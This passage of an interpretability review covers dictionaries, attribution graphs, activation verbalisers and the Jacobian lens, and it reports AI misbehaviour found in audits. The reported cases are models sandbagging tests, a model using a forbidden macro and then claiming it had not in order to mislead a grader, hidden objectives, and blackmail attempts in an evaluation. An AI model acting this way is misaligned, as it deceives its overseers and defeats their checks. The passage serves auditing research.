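This audit relied on behaviour and used no map, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. So behavioural tests can't establish the absence of a hidden objective either. None of this evidence refutes the claim that only a complete map could do so, but today's dictionaries are not complete. Marks thinks that people who valued SAEs as a step towards examining every part of a model should probably revise their views substantially. He was never one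 of them, and doubts that exhaustive interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind.

### Why discovery asks less of a dictionary

A dictionary with gaps and poor labels can still help with discovery, because the investigator only needs a hint. The agent that suspected bottled water didn't have to trust the feature behind its guess, since it could check the guess by asking one question about Switzerland. A wrong guess would have wasted only a little time. A monitor for harmful requests, by contrast, has to work on every prompt, and if its feature misses some harmful requests, they get through unnoticed. So an SAE can be worse than a linear probe at detecting a known concept and still be worth consulting when nobody knows what to look for.

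That gives SAEs a plausible use, but not a unique one. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared them to clustering and other methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data. He thought they could suggest useful hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they did this better than techniques that need less access to the model or no large upfront investment. *AuditBench* has since compared some of these alternatives, and several did better than SAEs.

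The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the efficiency claim. If a model already has a dictionary of features, checking which ones are active takes little effort and sometimes reveals what talking to the model does not. Training a new dictionary just for an audit would be harder to justify before trying easier ways to expose the hidden objective.

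## Tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still doesn't know what the model does with it. When researchers asked the model from the original auditing game for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", and features representing reward-model biases were active. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the answer and found that these features contributed only weakly. Ordinary recipe features contributed more, so training had apparently also given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

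To work this out, the researchers needed to know how features affect each other as well as what they respond to. Olah's 2020 plan was likewise to study the units first and then the connections, but the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing the connections. Lindsey's group applied it mainly to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

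### From a dictionary to a graph

The method uses a transcoder instead of an SAE. The transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output with only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ:

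a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ lists how active each of the layer's features is, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the layer's MLP. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the squared error of this approximation over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Computations are easier to trace with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But it also left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, so the simpler account is wrong if the original model contains that loop.

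Next, the researchers build a replacement model by putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. The replacement model's errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it for the one prompt they are studying. At each token and layer, they add back the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze some rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head takes from each position. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

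Freezing these things makes the direct effects between features linear: on that prompt, a feature that is twice as active has twice the direct effect. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is an edge in what the researchers call an attribution graph:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ of (d_s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here d_s,ℓ is the direction the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. J_ℓ accounts for all the paths between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

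For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can name Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To use invented numbers, suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and is connected with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". A feature for naming capitals has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same "Austin" feature. Multiplying each activity by its weight gives contributions of 2 and 1.2. If an error term contributes −0.2, the total is 3.0, and the "Austin" feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The graph shows where the total came from, except for the error term, which has no description and no inputs.

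A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people group these by hand. In a prompt about an invented acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers treated the features as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough.

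The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing groups of features in that model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet starting "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose each word as it came, and to look for a word that both rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

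*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces the graph back from "rabbit" to important features that were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then activated other features at the end of the second line, which made the model write "rabbit".

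If this is a plan, changing it at the line break should change how the line ends. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

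The plan also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", a word halfway through the line, the "rabbit" features activated features for making comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to choose wording that suited "habit" instead.

The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. One poem began with a silver moon and its "gentle light", and the model originally ended the next line with "the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

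This is good evidence because the model rewrote whole lines to reach the new ending, and a feature that only made one word more likely would not explain that. It doesn't show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The same doubt arose when Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary lacked features for some London boroughs.

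### Adding 36 and 59

A graph for the sum 36 + 59 showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model seems to get the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in a feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Researchers would be unlikely to choose citations as a place to study arithmetic, but they can find this kind of reuse by looking at a list of the texts that activate a feature. This is one of the better arguments for having a dictionary.

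The same feature also shows how easily people mislabel entries. From text examples alone, the researchers thought it detected sums ending in 5. They corrected the label after plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most concepts have no complete set of test cases, and Ameisen and colleagues wonder how much worse their labels must be for the dozens of features involved in refusing requests.

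### How much the dictionary contributed

Lindsey and colleagues argue for the efficiency claim, which earlier comparisons of probes and SAEs did not test. They accept that a linear probe may be enough to check a hypothesis someone already has. For instance, anyone who suspected planning could train a probe on the line break to predict the last word. But they expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part, and each wrong guess requires another experiment. With a graph, they say, a trained person can often see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing can take longer.

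The poem supports this, because the researchers found the opposite of what they were looking for. The evidence about speed is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues did not write down their hypotheses in advance or run a blind comparison with people using other methods, and they call their answer subjective. Earlier research had also found signs of planning in language models, so researchers could have had the idea without a dictionary, though nobody had worked out these details.

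It's also unclear whether this counts as mapping first. The researchers started with a transcoder that divides Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation into 30 million features, but they didn't use a finished list of what all the features do. They chose a prompt, found which features mattered, and then wrote most of the descriptions used in their explanations by hand. Automatic labels sometimes gave them a starting point, but they trusted human labels more.

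The descriptions also depended on the question. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for finding the capital, but the legal part might matter on another prompt. Descriptions of the induction heads in GPT-2 small depended on the question too.

A fuller map would also list connections that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to calculate these and found strong connections between many features that are never active together. Those connections have no effect in practice. For addition, they got a readable result by keeping only features that were active on the 10,000 sums. Elsewhere, they mostly found the connections hard to understand, and they say they have not reached their goal of a graph that holds for all prompts.

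Ameisen and colleagues estimate that building a dictionary of 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, in the form of a cross-layer transcoder, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. If people used it to make a thousand graphs, that would be less than four hours per graph, which seems reasonable. The researchers also say that graphs made of ordinary neurons can give useful insights. Their features did better than neurons on every measure they tried, so the dictionary helps, but tracing doesn't strictly require one.

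### When the graphs don't help

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures take as long as the successes, finding one graph that gives such an insight takes four to eight hours of reading. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, each covering a small fraction of what the model does.

The researchers also trained dictionaries for an 18-layer research model:

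| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's dictionary has a larger reconstruction error, so its replacement model could well agree with the original less often.

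Error terms can make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A safety team would most want to understand unusual inputs like this one.

Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but it leaves out the induction heads, which find "Sally" because it follows the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly does not show how the model identifies 1945 as the correct answer. Methods that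 start from attention heads can explain such steps better, even without a dictionary.

A graph also shows only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". They had to know which questions to compare, so the unguided search they wanted a dictionary to allow wasn't enough.

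The interventions have weaknesses too. The researchers sensibly fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, but they usually changed several features at once and reported results for the layer where the effect was largest. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

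All this matters most when researchers claim that a model doesn't have a problem. Lindsey and colleagues think their method might catch a hidden goal by luck, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss something important. They think finding no problem should make people only slightly more confident that a model is safe. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao counts circuit tracing among the routes to full understanding, but notes that it gives up some rigour to work on frontier models.

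### Other groups and smaller models

Anthropic later released an open library for making these graphs, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in its fellowship programme. EleutherAI and the company Goodfire each built their own. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from these groups, Decode and Google DeepMind report that people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Like Haiku, Gemma 2 2B went from Dallas to Austin through Texas and also used direct shortcuts. But the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

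Goodfire's study can be compared with task-first work because it examined a behaviour of GPT-2 that researchers had already explained by hand, namely completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some transcoder features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and they promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The circuit found by hand had looked more general. Goodfire thinks the narrow features probably reflect how sparse transcoders learn, and that combining graphs for many years could recover a broader account. For this behaviour at least, the transcoder features added detail but did not make the algorithm clearer.

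### Curves cut into pieces

Addition is a clearer example of the same problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like turning clock hands. To find the last digit of a sum, the digits 0 to 9 can be placed 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 6 at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5. This rule works for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table would need 55 entries even if 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 shared one.

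Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. The researchers also compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph shows how the model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since studied such a shape directly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in text of a fixed width. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to keep count of the characters. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position along a curve, and that a family of features divides the curve into stretches. Attention heads then "twist" the curve as part of the calculation. The features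 describe the position on the curve fairly well, but someone who read them as separate concepts would miss that they belong to one quantity.

This is a stronger argument for a different catalogue than for having none. The features gave researchers pieces of the curve, and a catalogue organised by curves would be shorter than one that lists every piece. There is also some evidence that the model uses the curve. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small model trained to predict line breaks, removing the part of the activations that holds the count had no effect early in training but had a growing effect as the curve formed. Other models may differ, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks.

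Attention needs a similar extension. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on features at both positions. A graph that explained attention would therefore have to consider pairs of features, which far outnumber individual features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention a version of the method that accounts for attention, but when they wrote, nobody had reproduced it on open models.

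### Long reasoning and agents

The rabbit couplet is only a few words long, but models that reason before answering can write thousands. Anthropic says that understanding a graph takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and that longer prompts would require improvements to both the method and how people read its results. Each graph explains one token. At one to two hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about six months to a year of full-time work. AI agents that work through many steps can produce much more text.

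Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ask whether language model agents could interpret the graphs, propose hypotheses and run the tests. They also list long contexts and reasoning models as open problems. Until those are solved, researchers will have to choose which tokens to trace. Tracing may be more practical for checking a suspicious step. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number and suggested an answer, the model sometimes wrote out a calculation that led to that answer. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion, which the written steps did not reveal.

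## Reading activations in words without a feature dictionary

Attribution graphs take hours to read, partly because someone has to work out what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) likewise describes the outputs of SAEs as complex and in need of interpretation. Newer methods turn an activation straight into words. If they work on the largest models, they are the most direct evidence that people can study such models without first building a catalogue of features.

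In the simplest method, which needs no training, researchers insert an activation into a prompt in place of a word and let the model continue. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), this worked poorly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. When researchers asked what the document behind the activation was about, the model's answer was that the document was empty. Having the model continue a scientific abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

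### Asking questions about an activation

Training helps a language model describe activations in words. LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains one model to answer questions about another model's activations. To get training examples with known answers, researchers give the model being studied an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation. They then write a question that the instruction answers and train the other model to answer it from the activations.

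*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) used more varied training data, adding classification tasks and prediction of the text around an activation. Even narrowly trained oracles did well on tests unlike their training, and each added dataset improved the results. In one example, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the game and the word.

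The largest model with published oracles here is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that oracles did better if they were first trained to turn activations into text. A simple exercise, reproducing up to 50 tokens that came before the activation, often worked as well as a much more elaborate one. But after two or three million examples of the simple exercise, the oracles sometimes tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

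These oracles were also unreliable. Rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When one oracle was asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had used a minimal training recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could score very well on the tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text. It would then tell researchers nothing they couldn't learn by reading the conversation. The paper also finds faults in the LatentQA dataset and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers. The original method has been difficult to reproduce, too. *Doc2LoRA* leaves LatentQA out of its comparison because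 the released code and model did not work, and a broken baseline would have made its own method look better by comparison.

### A learned list of concepts in the middle

An oracle receives the whole activation, so nobody can tell which part of it an answer came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), from Transluce, puts a bottleneck between the activation and the answer. An encoder turns the activations into a few active concepts from a learned list, and a decoder has to work from those concepts alone. The researchers train both on web text cut into three consecutive pieces. The decoder has to predict the last piece, so the encoder learns to pass on whatever helps with that prediction. They then train the system to answer users' questions.

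The decoder's predictions improved steadily during training, but some concepts tended to fall out of use, as features do in an SAE. The researchers added a loss term to prevent this. Without it, the concepts' interpretability and coverage stopped improving or got worse.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* builds a general argument on this design, in reply to Google DeepMind's pragmatic essay and Leo Gao's ambitious one. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research needs to be grounded in measurable behaviour, but argues that this side pays too little attention to how networks combine simple parts into complicated computations. It says the ambitious side does pay attention to this, but that its route to understanding seems "very indirect and potentially impossible".

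The essay instead proposes training an AI assistant on a task it could do well only by learning about a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions. Researchers would give it large amounts of data and computing power, and design it so that people can access what it has learned. On this view, the assistant should have the complete understanding that Gao wants, and its answers should be as testable as DeepMind wants.

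But the assistant in *Predictive Concept Decoders* does contain a map, because its encoder learns a general list of concepts that researchers can describe as they do SAE features. Unlike an SAE's dictionary, the list has to help predict behaviour rather than reconstruct activations, and nobody has to read it before asking a question. The essay says sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. This is an argument for a list that a machine builds and mostly uses itself, rather than for having no list.

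Such an assistant also might not approach a complete understanding. It learns from web text, so it would probably have the same trouble with rare concepts as Claude's feature dictionaries do.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente's group trains two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces

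loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the share of the variance that survives the trip through words:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0.

The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To avoid this, the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and the main training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet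 explained at least 65%, so a few paragraphs of English seem to lose about as much as a dictionary with millions of entries, although the models and layers differ.

Researchers have used the method on some of the largest models available. They trained NLAs for Opus 4.6 and used them in its audit before release, and Anthropic also used one on Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line claiming that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

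NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. That is much less than the 3,800 hours Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, but an NLA covers only one layer. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. The researchers consider doing this for much longer conversations impractical.

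### What the descriptions turned up

The best evidence that NLAs can lead to a discovery comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept suggesting that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them.

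An activation oracle might have confirmed that the model represented the user as Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask. The question would also have suggested a plausible answer for the oracle to guess. So NLAs offer some of the unguided search that people wanted from a feature dictionary.

The researchers tested more systematically whether Opus 4.6 recognises evaluations without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if any description clearly referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

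These percentages don't measure how suspicious the model is. A response is flagged if even one of its 50 descriptions is, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

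The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. For the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Opus 4.6's activations. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

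Putting the word "mouse" into the description might have made the model more likely to say it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common, and was more effective than adding a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

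### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training another model. Their Jacobian lens asks which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. To compute it, they measure how a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

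J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The model already uses the matrix W_U to turn its final activations into token scores, and norm is its usual rescaling. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The researchers compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer by training to match the model's final prediction. On a question that the model answers "red" by first identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens produced fragments of words until fairly late layers. The tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start, which predicts the answer well but doesn't show the intermediate steps. Across six sets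 of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps best, and it beat the other two even when averaged over only ten prompts.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular, and an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. Swapping these concepts changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6.

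They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. On Haiku 4.5, the swap produced the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of cases. The figure was 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the largest model in this comparison, so the method did not get worse with model size over this range. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

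The lens also takes much less compute than an NLA, since reading a layer requires only one matrix multiplication. But it can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Some of its lists make no sense, and it reveals very little in roughly the first third of the model.

The Jacobian lens also comes close to being a map, since it gives a labelled direction at each layer for every token in the vocabulary. This catalogue takes little work to build because it uses the model's vocabulary as the list of concepts, without discovering which concepts the model uses.

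### What the J-space leaves out

Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but its influence is far out of proportion to that share.

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then scaled both parts to the same size and swapped in the corresponding part of another concept. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

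Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in one language and replaced that language with another in the J-space:

| Task with a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
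| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Character counts in text with a fixed line width gave a similar result. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and a swap changed the answer to 65. When the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap didn't affect where it broke the line. The model must still have kept count, probably along the curve that Gurnee's earlier study found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

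The researchers also removed the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging sentiment, but under the strongest version of this removal, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Anthropic says the model doesn't need its J-space for things like fluent speech or recalling simple facts. The claim about recall is too simple, since Sonnet's scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

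For safety, it matters whether a dangerous plan would appear in the J-space. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional", before the model had written anything. Removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This resembles the result Lindsey's group got with a steering vector and has a similar weakness, since the removed directions might represent more than awareness of being tested. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a misaligned habit could become as automatic as breaking a line of text, and that the lens might then miss it.

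### Checking an explainer

Verbal descriptions are easy to believe because they are easy to read, but NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text they describe. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse.

Fraser-Taliente's group looked for signs that separate true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these tests use claims about the input, because anyone can check those against the text.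 Users mostly care about claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody knows whether the same signs work for those.

A description also doesn't show which part of the activation supports it. Because the verbaliser is a full-sized language model, it could make an inference that the original model never made. The Jacobian lens has an advantage here, since each word's score comes from a known direction that researchers can remove or swap. A predictive concept decoder falls between the two. Its answer has to come from the concepts that passed through the bottleneck, but how it used them is as hard to trace as in any other language model.

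The two copies in an NLA might also develop a private code, in which words don't have their ordinary meaning. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change reduced the explained variance only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information. They expect that a code could still emerge with enough training.

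None of these checks uses a feature dictionary, but others do. The researchers compared NLA descriptions with the SAE features active at the same point and generally found strong agreement, though the descriptions were often more specific. They also used an attribution graph to investigate why Opus 4.6 reported 491, the correct answer to a sum, when a rigged tool returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer in advance and relied on that result. The graph supports this account, since features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

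Dictionaries also helped, though less visibly, in the auditing game, where agents with an NLA found the hidden objective without access to the training data. The researchers applied the NLA to a layer just before the middle of the model because Lindsey's group had found a feature for reward-model biases there. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Without the earlier work, an auditor might have picked the wrong layer and missed the objective.

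Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used SAE features to find out what their lens misses. Only a small fraction of the features lay close to the J-space, and those outside it were mostly for grammar and bookkeeping. This is mildly reassuring, but the SAE dictionary it relies on is also incomplete.

These methods count against the necessity claim. They have produced explanations of behaviour in some of the largest models, and several of those explanations passed causal tests that didn't require a dictionary. But an auditor who uses them and finds nothing gets little more assurance than from an SAE. An NLA leaves 20% to 40% of the variance in its layer undescribed, and the J-space leaves out at least 90%. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with an implanted backdoor might be unable to describe its own trigger, even though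 mechanistic methods can detect it.

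## Trying to understand very small networks completely

Every method for interpreting large models leaves part of the model undescribed, perhaps only because the models are so big. Some researchers have instead tried to explain small networks completely, since a complete map should be possible there if it is possible anywhere.

### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream, so tracing what it does means examining thousands of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

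The models have roughly the design of GPT-2 and learned from Python code written by larger models. After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, another program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. The program freezes all the other nodes at their average values and minimises

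task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets how much a small circuit is worth. The researchers mostly used circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which is like giving the right continuation a probability of 86%.

The averages come from the whole range of training text, so the test is stricter than the one Wang's team used on GPT-2 small, which averaged only over similar sentences. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit's nodes. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the rest of the model could not compensate for their loss.

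### How the model closes a string

A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that applies this rule has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either type, so it shows where the mark is. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the location signal to find the opening mark and copies the signal for the type of mark to the current position.

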